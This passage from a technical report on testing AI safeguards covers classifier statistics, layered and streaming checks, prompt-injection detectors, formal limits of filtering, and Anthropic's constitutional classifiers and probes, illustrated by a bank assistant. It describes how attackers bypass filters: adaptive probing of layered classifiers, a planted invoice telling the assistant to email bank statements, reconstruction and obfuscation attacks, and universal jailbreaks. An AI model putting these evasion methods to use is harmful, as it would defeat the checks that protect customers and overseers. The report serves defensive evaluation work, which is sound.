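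This calculation assumes that violations time out as often as other requests. Hostile inputs may time out more often because they are unusually long or complicated, and an attacker who notices that slow requests go unchecked has a reason to send slow ones. If 10% of violations timed out, the fail-open classifier would catch only 89.1%. The bank should measure timeouts on attacks as well as on normal traffic.

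### Repeated attempts

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, the probability of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is approximately 3/n, so it is about 1% for n = 300, and the bank would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.1%.

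Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. The upper bound comes from the same calculation, so a check that has stopped 300 attempts could still have a 1% bypass rate, which would give an attacker who made 300 more attempts a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

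Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason, which makes them closer to one attempt than to 300. The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. Anderson's warning about tiger teams still holds, because more attempts do not make up for an approach nobody on the team thought of.

An average success rate of 1% can also describe very different situations. Every attack might have a 1% chance of working each time, so an attacker who keeps trying is likely to succeed eventually. Or 1% of attacks might always work and the rest never do. Repeating a failed attack is then useless, but an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it and share it with others. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that defeats the safeguards on most target questions in a domain.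 Testers should therefore try any successful attack on other targets before they report an average.

Limiting attempts can help as much as improving the classifier. If the bank suspends an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 4.9% chance of success before losing the account. She would need 20 accounts to get back to 63%, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get.

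### Several layers

Banks might also hope to make up for a mediocre check by adding another. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, they jointly miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they jointly miss 10%, and the second classifier adds nothing. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

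The second classifier's miss rate on attacks that the first one missed is the rate to measure, and its overall miss rate can be a poor guide to it. Suppose each classifier misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1% of attacks. If the second misses 40 of the 100 that the first missed, both miss 4%.

Errors often coincide for ordinary reasons. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may both fail on an unfamiliar language. Two services in the same data centre may go down together. An email that bypasses the gateway misses every check the gateway runs.

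Two classifiers' errors may look independent on a fixed test set, but they are not independent against an adaptive tester, who bases each new attack on what has already worked. Once she finds wording that passes the first classifier, she keeps it and submits new attacks until they pass both. The attacks that reach the second classifier are therefore no longer a random sample.

If two independent classifiers each pass 10% of attempts, an attacker who tries unrelated attacks at random needs 100 attempts on average to get past both. If the refusals show which classifier blocked the attempt, and she can keep what passed the first while changing the rest, she needs about 10 attempts for the first and another 10 for the second. The bank should therefore have its red team attack both layers together, rather than multiply two miss rates that it measured separately.

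A second layer is more useful when it relies on different facts from the first. Rewording an email may get it past two text classifiers, but it won't change the recipient's address. If the second layer checks that address against a list of confirmed recipients, the attacker has to find a different kind of weakness, such as a way to add her own address to the list.

### Guidance on evaluating safeguards

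Official guidance so far asks mainly for a documented argument that safeguards are good enough, and leaves the choice of tests to the developer. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from a UK government body, sets out a five-step process for developers of advanced models:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. "Users may not do this" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing this".
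2. List the planned safeguards. These include safeguards that stop someone with access from getting harmful output, ones that keep people from getting access at all, and ones that keep the others effective over time.
3. Document evidence that they work, such as red-teaming of single components or the whole set, static tests and automated attacks. Outside parties should gather or assess some of it.
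4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and share the justification with relevant outsiders.

The evidence in the third step mostly concerns violations that a check wrongly passes. The institute's summary doesn't mention tests for routes that avoid the check or for what happens when the check stops working. A developer could cover both in the first step by requiring the safeguards to work on every route and during an outage.

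It can be hard to decide from test results whether to release a model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a worked example, *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues. In it, a hypothetical developer red-teams its safeguards to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to evade them. The developer then uses this estimate to model how much the safeguards would deter misuse, and keeps updating the resulting risk estimate after release. Effort is a useful measure because it accounts for repeated attempts, which a success rate per attempt leaves out. The conclusion still depends on assumptions about how determined attackers are and how many there will be.

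NIST, the US national standards agency, released a second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in 2025. This guidance for developers includes appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. In the EU, companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for developers of the most capable models to use safety measures that are robust under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking.

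Two developers could follow all this advice and still publish figures that nobody can compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends shared benchmarks, false-positive rates on harmless prompts, and standard reporting of how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. It also recommends reporting separately on each major deployment configuration. Separate reporting would matter for the bank too, because a classifier with the same measured miss rate protects customers less in an application where it fails open.

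## Checks before the model runs

The input is the earliest point where the bank can block a request, before the model has read any account data or called any function. But a check at this point uses less information than any later one.

The bank's input check has five steps. It identifies the user and which models they may use, applies rules to the request's metadata, masks personal data, classifies the prompt, and screens retrieved documents for planted text. Deterministic code can handle the identity and metadata steps. Prompt classification and document screening depend mostly on statistical models, and masking uses both.

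### Identity, entitlement and metadata

An entitlement is a recorded permission for a person or program to use a particular model, function or set of documents. The customer's session might entitle her to use the ordinary assistant but not the model that staff use to investigate fraud. The check compares her identity with a list of entitlements. Blocking suits this step because the permission either exists or doesn't, and the bank can correct a wrong refusal by editing the list. The document search should apply the same list before it returns anything, which would prevent the unauthorised summary in the ISACA article.

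An entitlement check can also ensure that other checks run. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* describes an access rule that names a required guardrail. If a model call specifies a different one, Bedrock rejects the call with an access-denied error. With this rule, a developer at the bank could not skip the guardrail by mistake. The rule covers only calls to Bedrock, so an engineer could still avoid it by calling another supplier's model directly.

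Metadata means facts about the request other than its text, such as the size and type of a file, who uploaded it, or how many requests the account has made in the past hour. Blocking suits fixed limits, but rerouting is better for requests outside the range the bank has tested. For instance, if the bank has tested its classifier only on short documents, a rule could send a 200-page upload to a version of the assistant with no email function.

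### Masking and restoring an account number

If the customer types her account number, 40718826, into her question about the hotel, a pattern for eight-digit numbers will always find it, but it will also catch an eight-digit invoice number. Names and addresses have no fixed format to match. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the service detects such details probabilistically and lets developers add their own exact patterns.

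Bedrock's masks can be numbered tags such as NAME-1, which keep two people or two accounts apart. To put the original values back, the bank also needs a table that links each tag to its value:

1. The software replaces 40718826 with ACCOUNT-1 and stores the pair in a table that belongs to this session only.
2. The model reads the question with the tag in it and writes a tool call to look up payments for ACCOUNT-1.
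3. The software puts the real number back into the call, and a rule confirms that the account belongs to the logged-in customer.
4. The payment records come back. The software masks the number again with the same tag before the model reads them.
5. The model explains the double charge on ACCOUNT-1, and the software restores the number before the customer sees the answer.

The lookup fails without the third step because the bank has no account called ACCOUNT-1. Without the fifth step, a customer with two accounts can't tell which one the hotel charged, and her accountant gets an email that refers to a meaningless tag.

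Restoring the original values cannot undo every effect of replacing them with tags. If the hotel's invoice shows her account number with one wrong digit, the model receives only ACCOUNT-1 and ACCOUNT-2 and cannot detect that the two numbers are nearly the same. The model may also rewrite a tag as "your first account", which the software will not recognise.

The bank has to decide separately for each destination whether to restore the value. The customer may see her own number on her screen, but if the software also restores it in an email to an unconfirmed address, it undoes the protection just before the data leaves.

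### Classifying the prompt and screening documents

Some checks look for exact matches in the prompt. AWS's word filters, for example, block listed words and phrases, which is enough to catch a competitor's name. Developers can also define topics to deny. AWS's example is a bank that blocks requests for illegal investment advice. Recognising such requests takes a classifier that scores each prompt, so the bank could block prompts with very high scores and flag, hold or reroute those with intermediate scores.

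Akinrele and Gowda (2026) argue for this middle range in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They say a useful classifier should identify the prompts on which it isn't reliable enough to block by itself, and pass those to a more expensive model or a person.

A classifier checks a retrieved document for text meant to instruct the model. If it finds some in the hotel's invoice, the bank can leave the invoice out and have the assistant answer from the bank's records, but the customer's answer will then lack the information in the invoice. The bank can also let the invoice through with a flag, provided a later check at the email function can act on it.

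This screening is easy to leave out. AWS lets developers evaluate only the user's words and ignore search results and conversation history. That may prevent false alarms about the bank's own documents, but the invoice then reaches the model unscreened. AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists several places to attach a guardrail, including a single model call, a document query and an agent. For agents, it describes screening the prompts sent to the agent and the responses the agent returns, so the bank should run a marker test on documents that the agent fetches during a task.

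### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Suppose the customer writes, "Please follow the hotel's refund instructions." The instructions on the invoice are to email the guest's last three bank statements to a listed address. Her request is ordinary, and a real hotel might conceivably ask for proof of payment. But the request and the invoice together could lead the assistant to send account data to a fraudster.

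A check on the combined input covers both texts, but it still has to predict whether the model will refuse, ask the customer first, or send the statements. Blocking every such combination also blocks genuine refunds. A classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together has more information, but it can't run until the model starts writing.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) also describes users who ask for harmless components in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. A filter that examines one conversation at a time has no access to the others. The attack requires the user to know how the parts fit together, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that this often makes it impractical. For example, a user would already have to know a dangerous text to assemble it from single letters.

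### Formal limits of filtering

Glukhov and colleagues also make two formal arguments against filters that judge meaning. One uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can correctly judge the behaviour of every program a prompt might contain.

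The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that errs only by blocking harmless inputs. A bank's assistant, for example, has little need to accept programs, so it could refuse all of them.

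Their other argument concerns outputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, such as encryption, and that the user may know how to reverse it. It also requires the filter to treat a disguised forbidden text as forbidden. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, and P the permitted ones. If P contains some texts but not all, then some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. Any permitted answer could therefore be a forbidden one in disguise, and the filter would have to forbid it too. It follows that

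P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ,

so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

The proof depends only on whether a disguise is possible and does not estimate how likely one is. Real models also make mistakes when they transform text, though Glukhov and colleagues expect tools such as code interpreters to help. They state that this result does not prove input filtering impossible.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do prove a result about input filters. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, that it must accept ordinary prompts with high probability, and that ordinary prompts are highly varied. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A well-known one asks for

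f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret primes p and q. Whoever chose the primes can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and finish quickly. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square r repeatedly, t times in a row.

The proof constructs a model and a source of hostile prompts. Each prompt reads like ordinary text but carries an encrypted request, and the key is the solution to a puzzle. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. Without the solution, the filter cannot distinguish hostile prompts from ordinary ones, so it must either let them through or block ordinary prompts as well.

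Ball and colleagues extend the result to much more powerful filters, which fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key of its own. A related theorem covers output filters that run for longer than the model. Another covers filters that rewrite prompts, provided a hidden statistical mark in the text survives the rewriting.

The theorem about input filters shows that such a model could exist. An ordinary assistant does not look for puzzles in its prompts and solve them, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behavior may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cite the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a fair reason not to promise that a filter will work with every model, but it does not provide an estimate of how often a particular filter fails with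 a particular model.

The proof also doesn't cover filters that have as much computing power as the model or can read its internal state. Ball and colleagues doubt that an equally powerful filter would make sense, since someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. That worry is reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem, so their conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety is broader than what they prove.

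Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem and using access controls to limit what untrusted text can affect. For the bank, this means assuming some hostile prompts will pass the filter and restricting what the assistant can do in response.

### What current classifiers catch

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven prompt-injection detectors for missed attacks and false alarms. The best detector, a small language model they trained themselves, reached an F1 score of 0.988 on prompts held back from training. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts, drawn from public collections, that touched on subjects such as security or instructions to models.

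Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate on those 872 prompts still averaged 23%. In one training run, the detector gave 32% of the difficult harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9, and only about 5% scored between 0.1 and 0.9. A system that refers only uncertain cases to a person, as Akinrele and Gowda propose, would therefore still block the high-scoring prompts outright. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to be difficult, so the bank shouldn't expect the detector to block a third of its traffic, but it could still block a customer who asks how to recognise a fraudulent email.

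Harmful-content classifiers can do better on other misleading prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a 4.00% false-positive rate on XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about how to avoid "bombing" a school test.

Detectors also do worse on attacks from unfamiliar sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, used 105,000 examples from 18 datasets to train and test probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. Their AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, was 0.996 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn. Many of the datasets contain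 only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can do well by recognising a dataset's style.

Three publicly available detectors appear in both studies, though the versions of Llama Guard may differ. The first two columns of figures come from Fomin and the last two from Shire and Kim.

| Detector | Attacks in outside content caught | Harmless text stopped | Mixed injection attacks caught | Difficult harmless prompts stopped |
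|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 3.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| ProtectAI | 8% | 4.2% | 85.8% | 21.6% |

ProtectAI's detector caught 86% of attacks in one study and 8% in the other, so a single published rate is a poor guide to how it would handle the hotel's invoice. Fomin's own probe caught 66.7% of the attacks in outside content but stopped 6.8% of harmless text. If these rates held for the 100,000 documents in the earlier example, PromptGuard 2 would catch 37 of the 100 hostile ones and stop about 400 harmless ones, while the probe would catch 67 and stop about 6,800.

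General safety classifiers, which look for harmful requests of many kinds, have similar problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The two figures are not directly comparable, because nearly all the new prompts were harmful and over a third of the public ones were harmless. But the drop is real, since Young's overall results imply that the model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and may have favoured styles likely to get past the classifiers. The paper also gives a total of 1,445 prompts, but its counts for each source add up to 1,545.

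Young also found that two of the classifiers sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. An enforcement point that expects "safe" or "unsafe" can't read such an answer as a verdict, so what happens to the prompt depends on how the enforcement point is set to handle unreadable verdicts.

Studies differ even on whether the classifiers more often block safe content or miss unsafe content. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 of them, found that Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. But in Young's tests, the larger ShieldGemma model allowed 96% of harmless prompts and caught only 32% of harmful ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025) also found that classifiers tended to avoid false alarms but miss violations. PolyGuard-8B had one of the better results in *TRACE*, missing 9.58% of unsafe prompts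 and wrongly flagging 9.11% of safe ones.

Most of these figures come from fixed sets of prompts. Shire and Kim's attackers get no feedback and never adapt. Fomin warns that good results on unfamiliar datasets do not show resistance to attackers who adapt, and cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences.

### What a bypass test must include

Besides adapting their attacks, the bank's testers need to cover inputs that the published tests mostly leave out:

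- **Other languages.** Shire and Kim and Young tested only English. Young cites earlier research in which classifiers consistently did worse in other languages. The bank should test every language that the model understands, because an attacker can choose any of them.
- **Long inputs.** Shire and Kim's two neural detectors read at most 256 and 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), less than many invoices contain. Testers should place violations throughout long documents and find out whether the software splits, cuts or refuses text over the limit.
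- **Retrieved content.** Each test document should arrive through the real search, in its real format. Format also affects false alarms. When Shire and Kim changed the format and surrounding text of difficult harmless prompts, their best detector flagged 81% of them.
- **Several messages.** Some tests should spread a request over a conversation, or over separate conversations, so that no single message breaks a rule.
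- **Images,** if the assistant accepts them. AWS claims up to 88% accuracy for its detection of harmful images and text, which leaves a considerable share of errors even at its best.

Identity and masking need separate tests. Testers can withdraw a customer's permission and immediately send another request from the open session. They can also run two customers' sessions at once, each with its own ACCOUNT-1, and confirm that neither customer receives the other's number.

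Every part of the test should also include harmless items, preferably from the bank's own traffic. Otherwise a classifier that blocks every document in Polish would get a perfect score for Polish.

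## Checks while the model is answering

Once the model starts writing, a check can examine the answer itself instead of predicting it from the prompt. But if the answer is streamed to the user, the check has to work from unfinished text and can block only the part that has not yet been sent.

How much this matters depends on the violation. If the assistant gives another customer's account number in its first sentence, stopping the answer after that doesn't help. But instructions for making a weapon have many steps, and someone who gets only the first two may have nothing usable. The bank should work out how much text each kind of harm requires before deciding how much can go out unchecked.

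### Buffered and asynchronous checking

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock Guardrails. In synchronous mode, the default, the service holds back one or more chunks of the response and applies the configured policies before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk as soon as the model generates it, scans in the background, and blocks later chunks if it finds a violation.

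Suppose a 20-word chunk is ready every half second and a scan takes 0.7 seconds. In synchronous mode, each chunk reaches the customer at least 0.7 seconds late. In asynchronous mode, the scan adds no delay, but if the first chunk contains a violation, the customer sees it immediately and gets the second chunk before the scan finishes, so she has 40 words by the time the block takes effect.

Synchronous mode can also mask a number, which asynchronous mode cannot do because the customer has already received it. Even synchronous mode may miss a number split across two chunks, unless the service holds both chunks together.

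The application chooses synchronous or asynchronous mode when it calls the model. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026), a draft reference page for one of its streaming functions, lists "sync" and "async" as the values of an optional setting. A developer who wants faster answers could switch to asynchronous mode without changing the guardrail's policies, so the bank has to check the setting in every application.

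The email to the accountant needs neither mode. Nobody reads it while the model is writing, so the bank can check the finished text.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a check on streamed answers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should permit and restrict. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote sample questions and answers for each category. The team translated and paraphrased these, combined them with known jailbreaks, and used them to train two classifiers.

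One classifier reads only the prompt, and a second reads only the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops streaming the answer.

The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error meant that a system designed to stop immediately was in effect running in something like asynchronous mode, letting through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

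The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so the team trained new, smaller classifiers. On automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. The human testers had attacked the prototype, not the smaller classifiers, so the study doesn't show that a single system had both the low refusal rate on real traffic and the resistance to 3,000 hours of attack.

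### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's older design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two kinds of attack that got past it. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking prompt, and the model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in coded language that may make sense only to someone who has the prompt. Both attacks take advantage of the fact that separate classifiers check the prompt and the answer, so neither classifier has access to both.

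Such attacks also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive wrong instructions. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

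Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt:

1. It assesses the prompt alone, as the older input classifier did.
2. As the model writes, it takes the new tokens in batches and evaluates each batch together with the prompt and the answer so far.
3. If its score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer.

The existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges, so the team did not need a new training method. The system can reuse computations from earlier batches instead of reprocessing the whole conversation each time. Even so, the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to read the answers too.

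### Putting a cheap classifier first

To reduce that overhead, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier, which makes the final decision. Because a false alarm by the first classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the team could set that classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly all the attacks in their internal test data.

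The saving is easy to reproduce. Let the expensive classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The cheap one costs about a third of that, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the expensive one, so the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

The first-stage classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units, or 77%. The cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the second-stage classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report that the complete system used 5.4 times less compute than their earlier exchange classifier, and they attribute a factor of 3 to a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier. Multiplying 2.3 by 3 gives about 7 rather than 5.4, perhaps because of rounding or compute that this simple calculation leaves out.

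A cascade can lose attacks that the expensive classifier would have caught. Its detection rate is

P(cheap one flags) × P(expensive one flags, given that the cheap one did).

If the first, low-compute classifier flags 95% of attacks and the second, higher-compute one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. An attacker needs to fool only one of them, because both must flag an item to stop it. In the layered designs discussed earlier, either check could stop an item by itself.

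### Linear probes

Since most of the remaining cost was in the screening, the next step was to make screening almost free. A linear probe does this by using the guarded model's own activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway as it writes. At each token t, the probe multiplies the activations ψₜ by a list of learned weights W and adds a constant b:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b.

The standard logistic function σ converts this score into a probability of harm, so a score of zero becomes 50%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the separate, smaller Gemma 3 4B as a classifier would take about 8 billion per token, some 21,000 times as many.

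A plain probe has two weaknesses on streamed text, and the team changed the training to deal with both.

**Smoothing.** One odd token can produce a very high score and stop a harmless answer. In training, the team therefore averages the scores over the latest M tokens, with M = 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%. Without averaging, the single high-scoring token would have given a probability of over 99.9%. In live use, the system replaces this window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and needs only one stored number. Smoothing probably lets a few more harmful words out on a live stream, because a harmful passage has to continue for several tokens before the average rises.

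**A weighted loss.** The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge every point along the way. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one of them goes on to explain how to make a poison. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so push the probe towards 50% on text that is entirely innocent. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by how strongly the probe suspects harm there:

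L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

Here y is the label for the whole exchange, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favor the most suspicious tokens, and the team used τ = 1. If the safety paragraph scores −4 and the recipe scores 3, each recipe token gets about 1,100 (e⁷) times as much weight as each token in the paragraph. The harmful label therefore has almost no effect on how the probe treats the paragraph. In a harmless answer, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on any confident false alarm. This suits streaming, where one false alarm is enough to cut off the rest of the answer.

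Fewer attacks got through with this weighted loss than with the one Sharma and colleagues preferred, which uses the highest score so far as the prediction. Using every layer of the model also helped. The best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on static data, drawn from about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get weapons information. It did better than the low-compute classifier and nearly as well as the high-compute one. But it also flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which is a good reason not to use it alone to refuse requests.

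### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for production, the probe monitors every exchange while the model is writing. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange as well, and the final score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a refusal threshold of zero, chosen here only for illustration, the system would let the answer continue, even though the probe alone would have stopped it. If the classifier had given −2 instead, the final score would have been 0.20 and the system would have stopped the answer.

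Combining the probe with the high-compute classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On the red-teamers' exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the high-compute classifier's than the low-compute classifier's did. The benefit of pairing any two layers depends on how well one does on the attacks that the other misses. The probe and the high-compute classifier together had a lower attack success rate than either alone, and a lower one than the two classifiers combined. The team chose the mixing weights on the same data it used for testing, which favours the combinations somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well.

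The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. If its own cost is close to zero, the average cost is

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units,

about one eighth of the 0.43 units for the cascade with two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report the same factor of 8, and a reduction of about 40 times compared with the single exchange classifier.

The bank could not simply copy this design, because a probe needs the model's activations, and a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't receive them. A probe trained on one model may also not work on its successor, so the developer has to retrain and retest it for each model.

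### What the refusal rates show

Anthropic ran the new system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported.

Most of that improvement didn't come from the new architecture. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older pair of classifiers, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The single exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the two-classifier cascade 0.036%, so the newest system refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it. The measurements also come from different models and periods.

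The 0.05% counts all flags, including any that caught real attempts to get weapons information, so the false-positive rate may have been lower. The average also hides differences between users. A bank's customers would almost never trigger a classifier for biological weapons, while a virologist might do so every day.

### What the red-teaming shows

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty programme for each of their four systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Language models judged the answers using a scoring guide.

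The older pair of classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand. The newest system had 1 in about 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand, over an estimated 1,736 hours. Based on these figures, Cunningham and colleagues call the newest system the most robust of the four.

Counts this small leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose each query has the same small chance of revealing a vulnerability, independently of the others. The number found then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. An exact 95% interval for the expected number λ excludes values so low that a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability below 2.5%. It also excludes values so high that a count at least as low would have a probability below 2.5%. For one vulnerability, the limits solve

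1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025,

which gives λ = 0.025 and λ = 5.57. Dividing by 198 gives 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. For 13 vulnerabilities, the limits are 6.92 and 22.23, and dividing by 695 gives 0.010 to 0.032. The table adds intervals calculated in the same way for the other two systems to the figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Relative computing cost |
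|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 3.5 |

The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap over most of their length. Two intervals can overlap even when a real difference exists, so it is worth comparing the counts directly. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the newest received 22% of the queries. If both were equally hard to break, the probability that at most one of the 14 would turn up in the newest system is

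0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

A result this favourable to the newest system would therefore occur by luck about one time in seven.

The evidence is somewhat better for exchange classifiers, which judge the prompt and answer together, as a group. The three systems of this kind had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the older pair had the other 13. If the three were no harder to break than the older pair, the older pair would have had 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. That figure makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because the grouping was chosen after the results were known. The counts don't support ranking the three systems against one another.

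Other differences between the tests make even these comparisons uncertain:

- The systems guarded three different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little for the first two, because earlier work found that the classifier mostly determines how robust the whole system is.
- The team replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems. It also gave participants the old questions and scoring guides to practise on.
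- It changed the rewards to favour universal jailbreaks, which may have led people to try different attacks.
- The campaigns were separate, so the mix of testers and their experience could differ. A few very skilled people could account for much of a count as low as 13.
- Queries that refine the same idea aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest.

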